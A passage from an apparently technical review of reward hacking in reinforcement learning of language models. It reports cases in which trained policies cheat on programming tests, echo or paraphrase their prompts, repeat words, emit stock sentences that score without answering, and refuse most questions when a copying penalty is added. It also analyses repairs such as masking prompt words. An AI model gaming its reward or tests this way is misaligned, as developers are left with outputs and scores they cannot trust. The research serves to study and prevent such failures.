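OpenAI found a similar case in its own products. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which unintentionally favoured such words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but during training the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's outputs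 then went into later training data, which probably reinforced the habit.

### Seven hacks that did not last

A flawed reward does not always lead to hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports seven attempts to produce hacking with GRPO, all of which failed. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word, and coloured tiles show which letters are right (green) and which are in the word but in the wrong place (yellow). A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned to play from a scripted teacher, then trained on a reward for coloured tiles. It could exploit this reward by collecting yellow tiles and delaying the solution. An attempt counted as a hack if the final policy earned more reward from tiles but did worse on a score for solving games quickly.

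At first the reward averaged the tiles over the turns of a game, and collecting them gave only 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than normal play. Two of these runs produced better players, which solved 66.5 and 68 per cent of games, up from 57.5. To make the exploit more rewarding, the experimenter then added up the tiles instead, so that longer games scored higher. With extra weight on yellow tiles, the exploit's advantage over normal play grew to about 1.2. The starting policy already played the kind of game this reward favoured, with a correlation of 0.47 between length and reward across 200 of its games.

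In that run, the average game lengthened to 6.00 turns partway through training, then shortened to 3.75 by the end. The final policy earned no more from tiles than the starting one. The result was the same without the KL penalty. The model was capable of the exploit, because when the experimenter fine-tuned it on examples from a script that collected tiles at the expense of solving games, it learned to do the same.

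A nonzero starting rate, a large lead and no KL penalty were therefore not enough here. The runs may have been too short. If they had 100 groups of eight games, like the experimenter's main training run, the policy played about 800 games. With Prime Intellect's batch size of 128, 100 steps produce 12,800 answers. The exploit also requires a plan over several turns, and the policy was already a competent player when training began. Repeating a prompt is much more like inserting "silver" than like this exploit. Each Wordle attempt ran only once, so chance could have decided some of them.

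### Group size, model size and chance

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest set of repeated runs. In its 325 runs, Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters solved programming problems and could cheat on the tests. The paper records the first step at which a model cheated in at least half of its answers. A policy that cheated more before training sometimes took longer to reach that point than one that cheated less, so the starting rate alone does not predict the timing.

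Sampling more answers per prompt could make the model learn the shortcut sooner. If the total number of answers per step is fixed, larger groups don't produce more echoes, since 128 answers with a 2 per cent echo rate contain between two and three on average. But a lone echo gets a bigger advantage in a larger group, √15 (3.9) among 16 answers compared with √7 (2.6) among 8. If the developer fixes the number of prompts instead, larger groups also mean more answers per step and more chances to find the shortcut.

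The order of the prompts also had a large effect. Cheating took over earlier when easy problems came first, perhaps because correct answers to the hard problems at the end were too rare to stop it from spreading. Four orders that Deng and colleagues designed and selected by simulation delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four ordinary orders.

Identical set-ups also gave different results. Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median timing of five more with the same settings, and their average error was 23.5 per cent. Differences of a few steps between single runs, like some in the "silver" experiments, therefore mean little.

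Evidence on how model size affects reward hacking is mixed. With no extra instructions, use of "silver" began rising sharply at step 64 in a 1-billion-parameter model and at step 66 in a 3-billion-parameter one. When the prompt allowed the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, the smaller model took 51 steps and the larger one did not adopt the word within 100. Prime Intellect infers that larger models hack more slowly, but Pang and colleagues cite evidence from games and control tasks that more capable agents were better at exploiting flawed rewards.

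Model size may matter most for exploits that are hard to carry out. When Wang and colleagues directly asked their Qwen model to produce each rewarded feature, it produced the words every time but the format in only 66 per cent of trials. The format also spread much more slowly in training. Copying the user's question takes almost no skill, so even a very small policy could do it.

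## What policies trained on these rewards did

Several policies have learned to repeat their prompts, and the clearest published case comes from machine translation. *Mending the Holes* describes an attempt to improve translation between about 100 languages using only monolingual text. There were no reference translations, so the reward came from MetricX, a model that takes a source sentence and its translation and predicts how experts would rate the errors, from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect).

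MetricX is a regression model trained to predict quality scores, and it computes neither a cosine nor an entailment probability. But it does compare the answer with the source text, and a copy of the source fully preserves its meaning.

### Translations that stayed in the source language

In one example from *Mending the Holes*, the model should have translated an English sentence about gymnastics safety into Chinese. The table gives the scores of four faulty outputs under MetricX and xCOMET, another learned quality model.

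| Output | MetricX (−25 to 0) | xCOMET (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 | 99.19 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| Chinese translation, written twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |
| Chinese translation with added content | −2.05 | 81.06 |

(The paper prints the 99.19 with a minus sign, presumably by mistake.) All four outputs scored well, and xCOMET scored the two that weren't in Chinese higher than the two that were. In another example, about a doorbell company, MetricX gave an English paraphrase −0.66 and a Chinese version with invented details −3.70. Neither example includes a score for a correct translation, so the examples show that bad outputs can score well, but not that bad outputs outscore good ones.

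The policy was LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. Training used GRPO with eight translations per sentence and a light KL penalty (β = 0.01). With MetricX as the only reward, the policy almost stopped writing in the requested language:

| Measure | Before training | After training on MetricX alone | Reference translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 0% |
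| Average length in tokens | 83.0 | 40.0 | 62.0 |
| BLEU, translating from seven selected languages | 15.7 | 1.5 | – |
| BLEU, translating into those seven languages | 18.8 | 3.3 | – |

The wrong-language figures come from GlotLID, a separate program that identifies languages, so they don't depend on the reward. The paper also reports a language consistency rate, the share of outputs in the requested language. For translations out of each of the seven languages, this rate was 89–90 per cent before training and 92–93 per cent after training with a repaired reward. For translations into Swahili, it rose from 83 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The 92.43 per cent error rate under MetricX alone corresponds to a consistency rate below 8 per cent.

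The policy had many chances to learn the shortcut. If 7.67 per cent of its outputs were in the wrong language, spread evenly over the prompts, about 47 per cent of groups of eight outputs contained at least one wrong-language output.

The paper does not separately count how many of the wrong-language outputs repeated the source, and the 92.43 per cent includes translations into a third language, such as the Korean one above. According to the introduction, policies simply repeat the source sentence, and MetricX gives such a copy a perfect score. The error analysis, however, describes paraphrases, and the printed examples are also paraphrases.

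Those examples also suggest that the policy could score well without reusing the source's words. The gymnastics paraphrase keeps most of the source's vocabulary. But when the policy should have translated a French sentence into German, it replaced nearly every content word with a French synonym ("employees" for "workers", "directives" for "instructions"), and MetricX still gave the output −0.37. MetricX apparently rewards text that means the same as the source, in any language and almost any wording. Even a scorer with no bias towards shared words would have this fault, because the reward doesn't include a check that the output is a translation.

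A much smaller policy, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, exploited MetricX in another way. MetricX accepts an optional reference translation as part of the same input text. The policy learned to write its translation twice in every output, so that MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. Neither of the two 8-billion-parameter models learned to do this.

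Part of the repaired reward was closer to the embedding scorers used elsewhere. It matched source words with words in the translation by comparing their vectors from BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model. If the policy copies a source word unchanged, the word matches itself. *Mending the Holes* reports that this can lead trained policies to mix languages within a translation, but doesn't give a count of such outputs.

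*SAGE* (2025) trained a policy to rewrite search queries, with a reward based on how well a search engine ranked the relevant documents for the rewritten query. The original queries already worked well, so the policy quickly learned to return them unchanged. The reward measured search results and didn't directly compare the rewritten query with the original, but the result shows how easily a policy settles on copying when the prompt itself is a high-scoring answer.

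### A cosine reward for social media posts

The closest match to a prompt echo under a cosine reward comes from a small project on social media. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to write posts about news articles for the platform Bluesky. The prompt gave the article's link, headline and description. The main part of the reward compared the policy's post y with real posts from the past:

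R(y) = max over past posts p of [cos(e(y), e(p)) · w(p)]

Here e is the small encoder MiniLM, and w(p) is a weight from 0 to 1 that reflects how much engagement a post received. The article doesn't appear in the formula, so a post could earn reward without discussing it, for example by making a fixed value statement. Copying the headline would probably also raise the score, since people who share an article often quote its headline.

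Krishnan and Evans describe a run of 347 steps. The eight posts in each group varied for about 80 steps, then became more alike, and after about step 100 all eight were identical. Each consisted of the article's headline followed by "URL:" and the link, all of which were in the prompt.

They say the model found identical answers "safe" because they produce no gradient. That can explain why the policy kept giving identical answers but not why it started, because GRPO doesn't reward a policy for reaching a zero gradient. The rewards they print give little sign that similarity drove the change, since the spread shrank while the average stayed almost the same. The eight rewards in an early group range from 0.21 to 0.48 and average 0.364. In a group from steps 80 to 100, they range from 0.35 to 0.38 and average 0.360. Two groups are little evidence, though, and they may have come from different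 articles.

The penalties are a more likely explanation. The reward also subtracted points for copying the prompt, repeating phrases, producing suspicious patterns and other faults. In early versions these deductions could total 2.8, while similarity typically earned 0.1 to 0.8. A bare headline with a link avoided most of the deductions. The copying penalty applied to repeating the full prompt but not to this shorter repetition.

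Later attempts produced other kinds of repetition. When Krishnan and Evans penalised posts in the same group for being too similar, the policy began repeating phrases within a single post, such as "-SpaceX -SpaceX -SpaceX". At another point, it recited the general instructions that preceded every prompt. They blamed the large penalties for this too, and reworded the instructions to stop it.

This is the most direct report of an echo under a cosine reward, but it rests on the researchers' own reading of the outputs. They didn't count the echoes or repeat the training without penalties, so the similarity term's contribution remains unknown.

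A later run of 200 steps, with corrected settings, produced more normal posts. Five of the six published outputs from the trained model contain the article's headline word for word, but this doesn't show that training taught the model to echo the prompt. A post by the untrained model about another article also opens with what looks like that article's headline, and quoting a headline is a reasonable way to share an article.

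### Mixed languages in Tibetan translation

In their work on Tibetan and Chinese, Zhang and colleagues compared the policy's translation with a reference instead of the source. They report that without a language check, the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese in the same output. They don't say how often, or whether the stray words came from the source sentence, which would make these outputs partial copies of it.

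They trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with four combinations of rewards:

| Reward | Similarity to the reference after training |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding similarity and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding similarity, no language check | 0.231 |

Only the last two rows (0.618 and 0.231) isolate the effect of the language check, since both include BLEU and embedding similarity. Comparing the first and last rows would mix the effects of removing the check and adding BLEU. The table has no run with embedding similarity alone.

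The model's similarity score fell from 0.559 before reinforcement learning to 0.231 after it. This doesn't look like ordinary reward hacking, because a policy that exploits a similarity reward should produce poor translations with high similarity. If the test used the same encoder as the reward, the mixed outputs also earned a low reward, and the policy failed to optimise it.

The similarity threshold may have contributed. Zhang and colleagues gave no similarity reward to answers that scored below roughly the level the model had reached before reinforcement learning, so once every answer in a group fell below that level, the similarity term no longer helped the policy recover. The experiment is good evidence that training needed the language check, but weak evidence that the encoder overrated mixed-language text.

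### Repeated words and repeated criticisms

*Beyond BLEU* (Wieting et al., 2019) trained models to translate Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English. The reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a translation and a reference. The encoder computed each embedding by averaging word-piece vectors, without accounting for context. In the first experiments, the policies learned to write long sentences, often by repeating words.

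The word-counting formula shows why. When words can occur more than once, it becomes

cos = Σ c_w r_w / (√Σ c_w² · √Σ r_w²)

where c_w and r_w are the numbers of times that word w occurs in the translation and the reference. Suppose the reference has five different words, and a translation contains three of them plus two wrong ones. The cosine is 3/5, or 0.60. If the translation uses each correct word twice, it rises to 6/√70, or 0.72. With three uses of each, it is 0.75, and further repetition brings it close to 0.77. The correct words increasingly outweigh the mistakes in the average, although the translation contains no new information.

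In this simple case, if k of a translation's n words are right, repeating those k words endlessly multiplies its score by √(n/k). The gain is therefore largest for the worst translations, while a perfect translation gains nothing because its cosine is already 1.

The human ratings fit this pattern. Wieting and colleagues added a penalty for translations that were longer or shorter than the reference, then had translators rate 200 sentences per language from 0 to 5:

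| Source language | Imitation only | BLEU reward | Similarity reward with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

All the systems were weak, but the similarity reward gave the best results in three languages. It gave the worst results in Turkish, where Wieting and colleagues found that repetition was a significant problem. The Turkish model also had the lowest BLEU score before training with a reward, and they suggest that the similarity reward works only if the model has already reached some minimum quality.

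Automatic measures did not show the decline in the translators' ratings. On Turkish, the policy trained on similarity scored 15.5 on BLEU and 67.8 on similarity, while the policy trained on BLEU scored 15.1 and 66.5. BLEU did not reveal the decline even though it was not part of the similarity reward.

The similarity reward can encourage translations that keep a name but lose the meaning. For the reference "Prof. Dr. Caglar continued:", the policy wrote "There are no Dr. Caglar", which the translators scored 0. The policy also wrote "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants", but the model trained only by imitation had produced the same sentence, so in that case the reward failed to remove an existing repetition.

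Compared with training on BLEU, training on the similarity reward improved accuracy on numbers by an average of 1.5 points and on names and other nouns by about 0.6, but barely changed accuracy on words such as "the". Wieting and colleagues note that nouns, names and numbers tend to influence sentence embeddings the most. A translator should get these words right, so some emphasis on them was useful, and it did harm only where the rest of the sentence got worse.

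*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different similarity measure, a prompted language model. The paper trained a model to critique other models' answers and rewarded critiques that resembled those written by people. At first, the reward measured recall, the share of the human criticisms that also appeared in the model's list. Adding a criticism can never lower recall, so the model wrote far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

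The next version used F1, which also takes into account the share of the model's own criticisms that match a human one. In long training runs, the model started to repeat identical criticisms. If the judge counted each copy as a match, writing one correct criticism three times alongside one wrong criticism would raise the share of matches from one half to three quarters. Averaged word vectors have the same problem, but here the scorer was a language model. A more capable scorer does not prevent repetition if the formula applied to its judgments rewards it.

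### Shorter summaries under an entailment reward

The best-documented training run with an entailment reward made summaries shorter and more accurate. Roit and colleagues used XSum, a dataset of BBC news articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. The opening sentence often contains facts missing from the rest. Human raters judged only 23.6 per cent of a sample of these summaries to be fully supported by the source, so a model that imitates them learns to invent details.

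The policy was a T5 model with 11 billion parameters that had already learned to summarise by imitation. Roit and colleagues trained it with an older algorithm than GRPO and combined the entailment reward with a KL term. They trained one version with a KL weight of 0.1 and another with a weight of 0.2. The version with the lower weight also sampled more varied summaries during training.

| Measure | Imitation only | Entailment reward, heavier KL | Entailment reward, lighter KL |
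|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Fully supported, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| People find the content important | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People find the summary concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

Three people rated each of 100 summaries per system. With the lighter KL weight, the classifier's approval rate rose by 30.7 percentage points and the human approval rate by 29.3. People therefore confirmed nearly all of the improvement, which is much stronger evidence than a rising reward alone.

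The classifier still accepted far too many unsupported claims. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had found unsupported, and 28 contained small additions such as a name, number, place or job title. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, and a policy can't learn to avoid errors that its reward doesn't detect. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. He had held the post, so the classifier may have relied on background knowledge.

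Coverage rose by about six points, which could mean that the policy copied more of the article or that it invented less. Copying whole sentences would have raised density sharply, but density stayed below 1. The standard definition of density is the sum of the squared lengths of the copied stretches, divided by the summary's length. Dividing density by coverage therefore gives the average length of the stretch that a copied word belongs to, which grew only from about 1.1 words to 1.3.

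The word counts also suggest that the policy invented less. Before training, the average summary had about 15.0 words that also occur in the article and 6.7 that do not. After training, it had about 13.3 and 4.4. The policy used fewer of the article's words than before, and coverage rose because the number of other words fell by a larger proportion. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying average length by average coverage, not from counting words in each summary.

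Some of the lost words must have been legitimate paraphrases, but many were probably inventions, since the share of fully supported summaries doubled. Roit and colleagues also prefer this reading. On Reddit posts, where summaries already copied longer stretches, the entailment reward raised density from 3.86 to 4.14. This is a slightly stronger sign of copying, but the change is still small.

The policy also learned to make safer claims. For the version with the heavier KL weight, Roit and colleagues looked at 60 changes that had altered the classifier's verdict, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, as when a report of two arrests lost the words "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". Both kinds of change weaken the claim, and an entailment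 reward favours weaker claims.

For the large model this was mostly an improvement. Its original summaries contained too many invented details, and raters found the new ones more concise and better at picking out what mattered. The same tendency went too far in a 220-million-parameter T5 model, whose summaries shrank to half the length of the references during training. Summaries from the 11-billion-parameter model and a 770-million-parameter one changed only slightly in length under the same settings.

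Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models can score well on the reward and still summarise, and that a larger reference model gives a better signal when summaries become uninformative. But small models don't always collapse. In their main results, the smallest model wrote summaries averaging 17.7 words, as long as the large model's, when trained with the lighter KL weight and less varied sampling. Summaries can shrink to as little as two tokens, as Pang and colleagues found with a different faithfulness classifier.

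More recent entailment rewards, such as the one Jeong and colleagues used for simplification, can be combined with other reward terms. When they are, the length or wording of the outputs doesn't show what entailment alone encourages.

### Runs without a visible shortcut

Some policies improved under embedding rewards with no reported sign of copying or repetition. Pappone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, using GRPO for 1,000 steps with six answers per question. The reward was the sum of the rescaled cosine similarity with a tutor's explanation and three simpler rewards for a correct final answer, the right format and a non-empty reasoning section.

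Three language models then compared anonymous explanations in pairs for soundness, clarity, completeness and focus. Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 47-point lead means an expected score of about 57 per cent.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity and ROUGE | 1542 |
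| ROUGE | 1507 |
| Language-model judge | 1481 |
| Baseline | 1467 |

The embedding reward did better than ROUGE, which counts shared words directly, and adding ROUGE to it brought no benefit. The advantage was in the explanations, since answer accuracy was nearly the same (0.581 with the embedding reward and 0.580 with ROUGE). The ratings came only from three language models, though none of them was the encoder that supplied the reward.

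Answers that copied the question were at a disadvantage in this set-up because they had to compete with real explanations, which the policy had already learned to write in the required format. When every answer in a group had the right format and the same final answer, the one most similar to the tutor's explanation scored highest.

Pappone and colleagues didn't measure how much their policy copied from the questions, and they warn that a policy could still exploit the reward in unforeseen ways. The judges' preferences make a complete collapse into copying very unlikely, but don't rule out milder effects, such as explanations that restate more of the question than necessary.

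With the language check in place, Zhang and colleagues also had some success. In a blind comparison judged by GPT-5.2, their policy's Tibetan headlines won 51.2 per cent of the time, and those of a model trained by imitation on all the data won 35.1 per cent. In translation, the imitation model won more often, by 59.2 per cent to 33.5. However, the translation policy kept more of its ability to answer questions about Chinese texts, averaging 47.0 on a reading test against the imitation model's 41.8.

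Their figures also suggest that training hadn't raised the translation policy's reward very high. The policy reached a similarity of 0.716 with the references, while the imitation model, which never trained on the similarity reward, reached 0.828. Longer or stronger optimisation might have improved the translations further or led the policy to a shortcut, but the policy made only one pass through the data with a low learning rate, so the results don't show which.

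The successes that Plashchinsky reports are harder to judge. The reward for the small GPT-2 models was the fourth power of the cosine similarity between their output and a stronger model's, which magnifies differences between high similarities. An average reward of 0.4 therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.80, and 0.7 to about 0.91.

When the task was to copy a sentence exactly, the average reward rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. This suggests that an embedding reward can train a small model to reproduce much of its prompt when the reference is a copy of that prompt. But an output can have a cosine of about 0.9 without being an exact copy. Plashchinsky also reports that the policy's word choices were still highly random at the end of training, whereas a model that had mastered copying should give each correct next word a probability close to 1.

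In another task, the policy had to rewrite a happy sentence as a sad one. The reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the randomness of the policy's choices fell almost to zero. Plashchinsky infers that the policy had found a family of negative rewrites that scored well. The curves would look much the same if it had settled on a stock sad phrase or copied the happy sentence with few changes. "I woke up feeling full of energy" and its sad version, "I woke up feeling drained and tired", share their first four words, so even an unchanged copy could score fairly well.

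Plashchinsky could have distinguished these possibilities by checking how many answers the policies trained on similarity got right. Plashchinsky already had programs that checked answers, and used them to reward the comparison models, but the results include only the reward, the policy's randomness and its KL divergence. Plashchinsky didn't keep the trained models, so anyone who wants to check them has to repeat the training.

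### The runs compared

The last column lists checks that didn't use the reward's own score.

| Run | Reward | Shortcut found | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mending the Holes*, 8-billion-parameter model | Learned translation quality, compared with the source | Echo or paraphrase of the source; other wrong languages | Language identification and BLEU |
| *Mending the Holes*, half-billion-parameter model | The same | Repetition of the whole translation | Count of outputs |
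| *SAGE* | Quality of search results | Echo of the query | Observation during training |
| Krishnan and Evans | Cosine with successful posts, minus penalties | Echo of headline and link; later, repetition | Their own reading of outputs |
| Zhang and colleagues, translation without language check | BLEU and cosine with a reference | Mixed languages; no echo reported | Their own reading of outputs |
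| Zhang and colleagues, headlines with language check | Cosine with a reference | None seen | Language-model judge |
| Wieting and colleagues, similarity alone | Cosine with a reference | Repetition and long outputs | Observation in early experiments |
| Wieting and colleagues, with length penalty | Cosine with a reference | Repetition in Turkish | Human ratings |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Similarity to human critiques, judged by a language model | Repetition and too many critiques | Benchmarks for the first version |
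| Roit and colleagues, largest model | Entailment by the article | Mild shortening, with better accuracy | Human ratings |
| Roit and colleagues, smallest model | Entailment by the article | Severe shortening in one run | Length |
| Pappone and colleagues | Cosine with a reference, plus correctness and format | None seen | Three language-model judges and answer accuracy |
| Plashchinsky | Cosine with a stronger model's output | None seen | None |

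## Masking prompt words and adding constraints to the reward

Developers can repair a reward without retraining its scorer. They can delete words from the texts before scoring, or add a penalty, cap or separate check to the score.

### Removing the prompt's words

Masking the prompt's words takes four steps:

1. List the content words of the prompt, along with their other forms, so that "tell" also covers "telling" and "told".
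2. Delete those words from the answer and from the reference answer.
3. Score what remains.
4. Give a fixed score if nothing remains.

In the running example, the masked words are "tell", "friend", "business", "partner" and "lied". The reference answer keeps "know", "say" and "sure". The echo has no words left, so its score against the reference falls from 0.40 to 0. The good answer close to the reference keeps "know" and "sure", and its score rises from 0.77 to 2/√6, or 0.82. The good answer with different wording stays at 0. Masking removes the echo's undeserved credit but doesn't help the scorer recognise a paraphrase.

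The fourth step needs an explicit rule because a trained encoder returns a vector even for an empty text, and the cosine of that vector with the reference could be anything. Zero is the obvious score for an empty answer. If masking leaves the reference empty, as it would when the correct answer is a copy of the prompt, no answer can match it. The developer can then score that prompt without masking or leave it out of training.

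Replacing the prompt words with a placeholder instead of deleting them would raise the echo's score. The echo would become five placeholders and the reference would contain two, so the placeholder would count as a shared word. The word-counting formula would then give the echo 0.76, nearly twice its unmasked score.

Masking also removes the penalty for repeating the prompt. If the policy echoes the prompt before giving the good advice, the unmasked score is 0.71, lower than the 0.77 for the advice alone. After masking, both versions score 0.82, so training on the masked reward neither encourages nor discourages repeating the prompt's words.

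### Penalties and caps on overlap

Other versions keep the reference answer intact. Let x be the prompt, y the answer, r the reference answer and e(·) the encoder. A developer who masks only the answer uses

R = cos(e(y without the words of x), e(r))

The good answer then scores only 2/√10, or about 0.63, because the reference still contains "tell" and "friend" and the masked answer can't match them. With word counting, this lowers the score of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, which makes no difference to GRPO if similarity is the only reward.

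Another option is to subtract a weighted similarity to the prompt:

R = cos(e(y), e(r)) − λ · cos(e(y), e(x))

A cap instead sets a limit c on the share of the answer's content words that come from the prompt. Answers within the limit keep their usual score, and all others get 0. The table gives scores against the reference answer, calculated by counting words.

| Reward | Echo | Good answer close to the reference | Good answer in other words |
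|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Prompt words deleted from both texts | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Prompt words deleted from the answer only | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Placeholder in both texts | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Half the similarity to the prompt subtracted | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0 |
| At most half the words from the prompt | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |

The subtraction works only for a narrow range of weights λ. An exact copy of the prompt gets a reward of cos(e(x), e(r)) − λ. To make this negative, λ has to exceed the similarity between the prompt and the reference, which is 0.40 here. But a good answer also loses reward because it resembles the prompt. Once λ passes 0.56, the fragment "know, say, sure" scores higher than the complete reference answer. With a trained encoder, a prompt and its reference may have a cosine of 0.8 or more, and the weight needed to prevent copying could then push the policy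 off topic.

A policy can easily satisfy a cap on the share of words taken from the prompt by padding its response. If it adds five unrelated words to the echo, exactly half the words come from the prompt, so the response passes. The padded echo then scores 0.28, while the good answer that uses different words from the prompt still scores 0.

Developers could also mask a list of stock phrases, but this hardly works when the scorer compares answers with a value statement. Deleting "honest", "fair" and "kind" from both texts removes all the content of the statement "Be honest, fair and kind". Deleting them only from the answer would still let the policy score well with a trained encoder by switching to phrases that aren't on the list, such as "truthful, just and considerate".

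### Where masking fails

Some answers have to reuse the prompt's words. If the user asks "Who lied, my friend or her partner?", masking leaves the answers "Your friend" and "Her partner" both empty, so the right and wrong answers get the same reward. Masking also erases the difference between "Her partner lied to your friend" and "Your friend lied to her partner". It is least suitable for entailment rewards that use a source text as the premise, because deleting the source's words from a summary would leave mostly words the source doesn't support.

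Masking prompt words often leaves only sentence fragments. "Tell your friend that her partner lied" becomes "your that her". Encoders learn from complete sentences, so their similarity scores for such fragments may mean little.

Masking prompt words does not affect a response that restates the prompt in synonyms. For example, "Ought you to inform your pal that her associate deceived her?" contains none of the prompt's content words and gives no advice. Policies may well learn to do this, since the translation model in *Mending the Holes* paraphrased its source sentences instead of translating them.

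No published training run seems to have masked the prompt's words before scoring, so these effects on a policy are inferences. The closest case is *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which masks copies of the policy's own answer. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model trained to play film characters. It described a video clip, reasoned about the scene, and then wrote the character's next line. One part of the reward measured how much the description and reasoning helped a frozen language model predict the true next line, so the policy could have raised this reward by writing a draft of the line into its reasoning.

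To prevent that, Wang and colleagues deleted a reasoning sentence before scoring if it met any of three conditions:

- It shared a sequence of four words with the answer.
- It shared a sequence of three words and contained more than half of the answer's words in the same order.
- It contained more than 80 per cent of the answer's words in the same order.

They also subtracted from the reward the share of sentences that met these conditions, or the maximum of 1 if there was no reasoning. Deleting whole sentences avoids leaving fragments, but it also removes any useful thought that shares a sentence with a copied phrase. Wang and colleagues chose not to look for paraphrases, because useful reasoning should be close in meaning to the answer. The same difficulty applies to prompt echoes. A relevant answer should be close in meaning to its question, so a filter that caught every paraphrase of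 the prompt would also catch good answers.

The trained model scored an average of 73.1 out of 100 from a language-model judge, compared with 69.9 for a model trained without this part of the reward. The comparison didn't include a model trained with this part of the reward but without masking, so the contribution of masking is unknown.

### Penalties for copying in trained policies

The simplest penalty applies only to exact copies. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses SARI, a measure that checks which words a simplified text keeps, adds and deletes. The reward is

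R = max(0, SARI/100 − P_copy) · P_len

The penalty P_copy is 0.5 if the output equals the source but the reference doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore isn't penalized for copying a sentence that the reference also leaves unchanged because it is already simple. But a policy can avoid the whole penalty by changing one word, much as Krishnan and Evans's policy avoided a copying penalty by repeating only the headline and link.

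P_len lowers the reward for outputs more than five words longer than the reference. For these outputs, it equals exp(−4ΔL/L), where ΔL is the number of extra words and L is the length of the reference. With a 20-word reference, a 25-word output keeps its full reward, but a 26-word output keeps only 30 per cent.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, ran a much larger test of copying penalties. Their policies answered questions with the help of retrieved passages, which were part of the prompt. A frozen checker, which works much like an entailment classifier, judged whether the passages supported each sentence. The reward was the share of supported sentences, which they rewrite as

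R = s_a + ρ · (s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of copied sentences, s_c is the share of copied sentences that pass the check, and s_a is the same share for sentences in the policy's own words. Copied sentences passed more often for every model and dataset, so copying more raised the reward even if the policy's own sentences got no better. Part of this advantage is legitimate: in a separate collection of answers, human annotators found errors in 1.9 per cent of copied sentences and 12.2 per cent of the others.

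The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. An empty sentence is one that the question alone would support, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The column for empty sentences gives their share of the supported sentences in the policy's own words.

| Training | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct short answers included |
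|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward, no KL penalty | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| Support reward and KL penalty | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| The same, with a copying penalty | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The copying penalty reduced copying, but the policy then declined to answer most questions. Its average reward from the checker still rose from 87.1 per cent before training to 92.0 per cent, so refusals must have reliably earned reward.

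Pham and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.071, the measured gap between s_c and s_a. GRPO may explain why such a small weight had a large effect. When all the answers in a group earn the same support reward, the penalty alone determines their advantages, whatever its weight.

The same kind of penalty did less harm to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Averaged over five datasets, copying fell from 38.0 to 15.5 per cent, while refusals rose only from 4.7 to 7.0 per cent. The model also wrote more supported sentences of its own, 1.41 per answer, up from 1.06. However, its answers became about a fifth shorter, and on ASQA they contained fewer correct short answers (28.2 per cent, down from 35.1). With one run per model, it is hard to say why refusals rose less in Llama than in Qwen.

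Without a KL penalty or a copying penalty, the Llama model hardly copied at all and settled on stock sentences such as "A film was made" and "A song was released". These earned a reward of 99.8 per cent, while the answers contained the correct short answer only 0.5 per cent of the time. A copying penalty wouldn't have lowered their reward. The sentences have no moral content, but they are a measured example of a policy learning phrases that score well on many prompts without answering them.

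Balancing the training data for overlap didn't prevent copying either. Pham and colleagues tried direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of a reward computed during training. They chose pairs whose two answers copied equally but differed in how well they were supported. Copying still rose from 38.8 to 44.9 per cent.

Their own repair gives no credit for copied or empty sentences, instead of subtracting a penalty. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

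- **Copying:** less than half of its words lie in stretches of five or more words that also occur in the passages.
- **Content:** the checker doesn't accept it with the question alone as the source.
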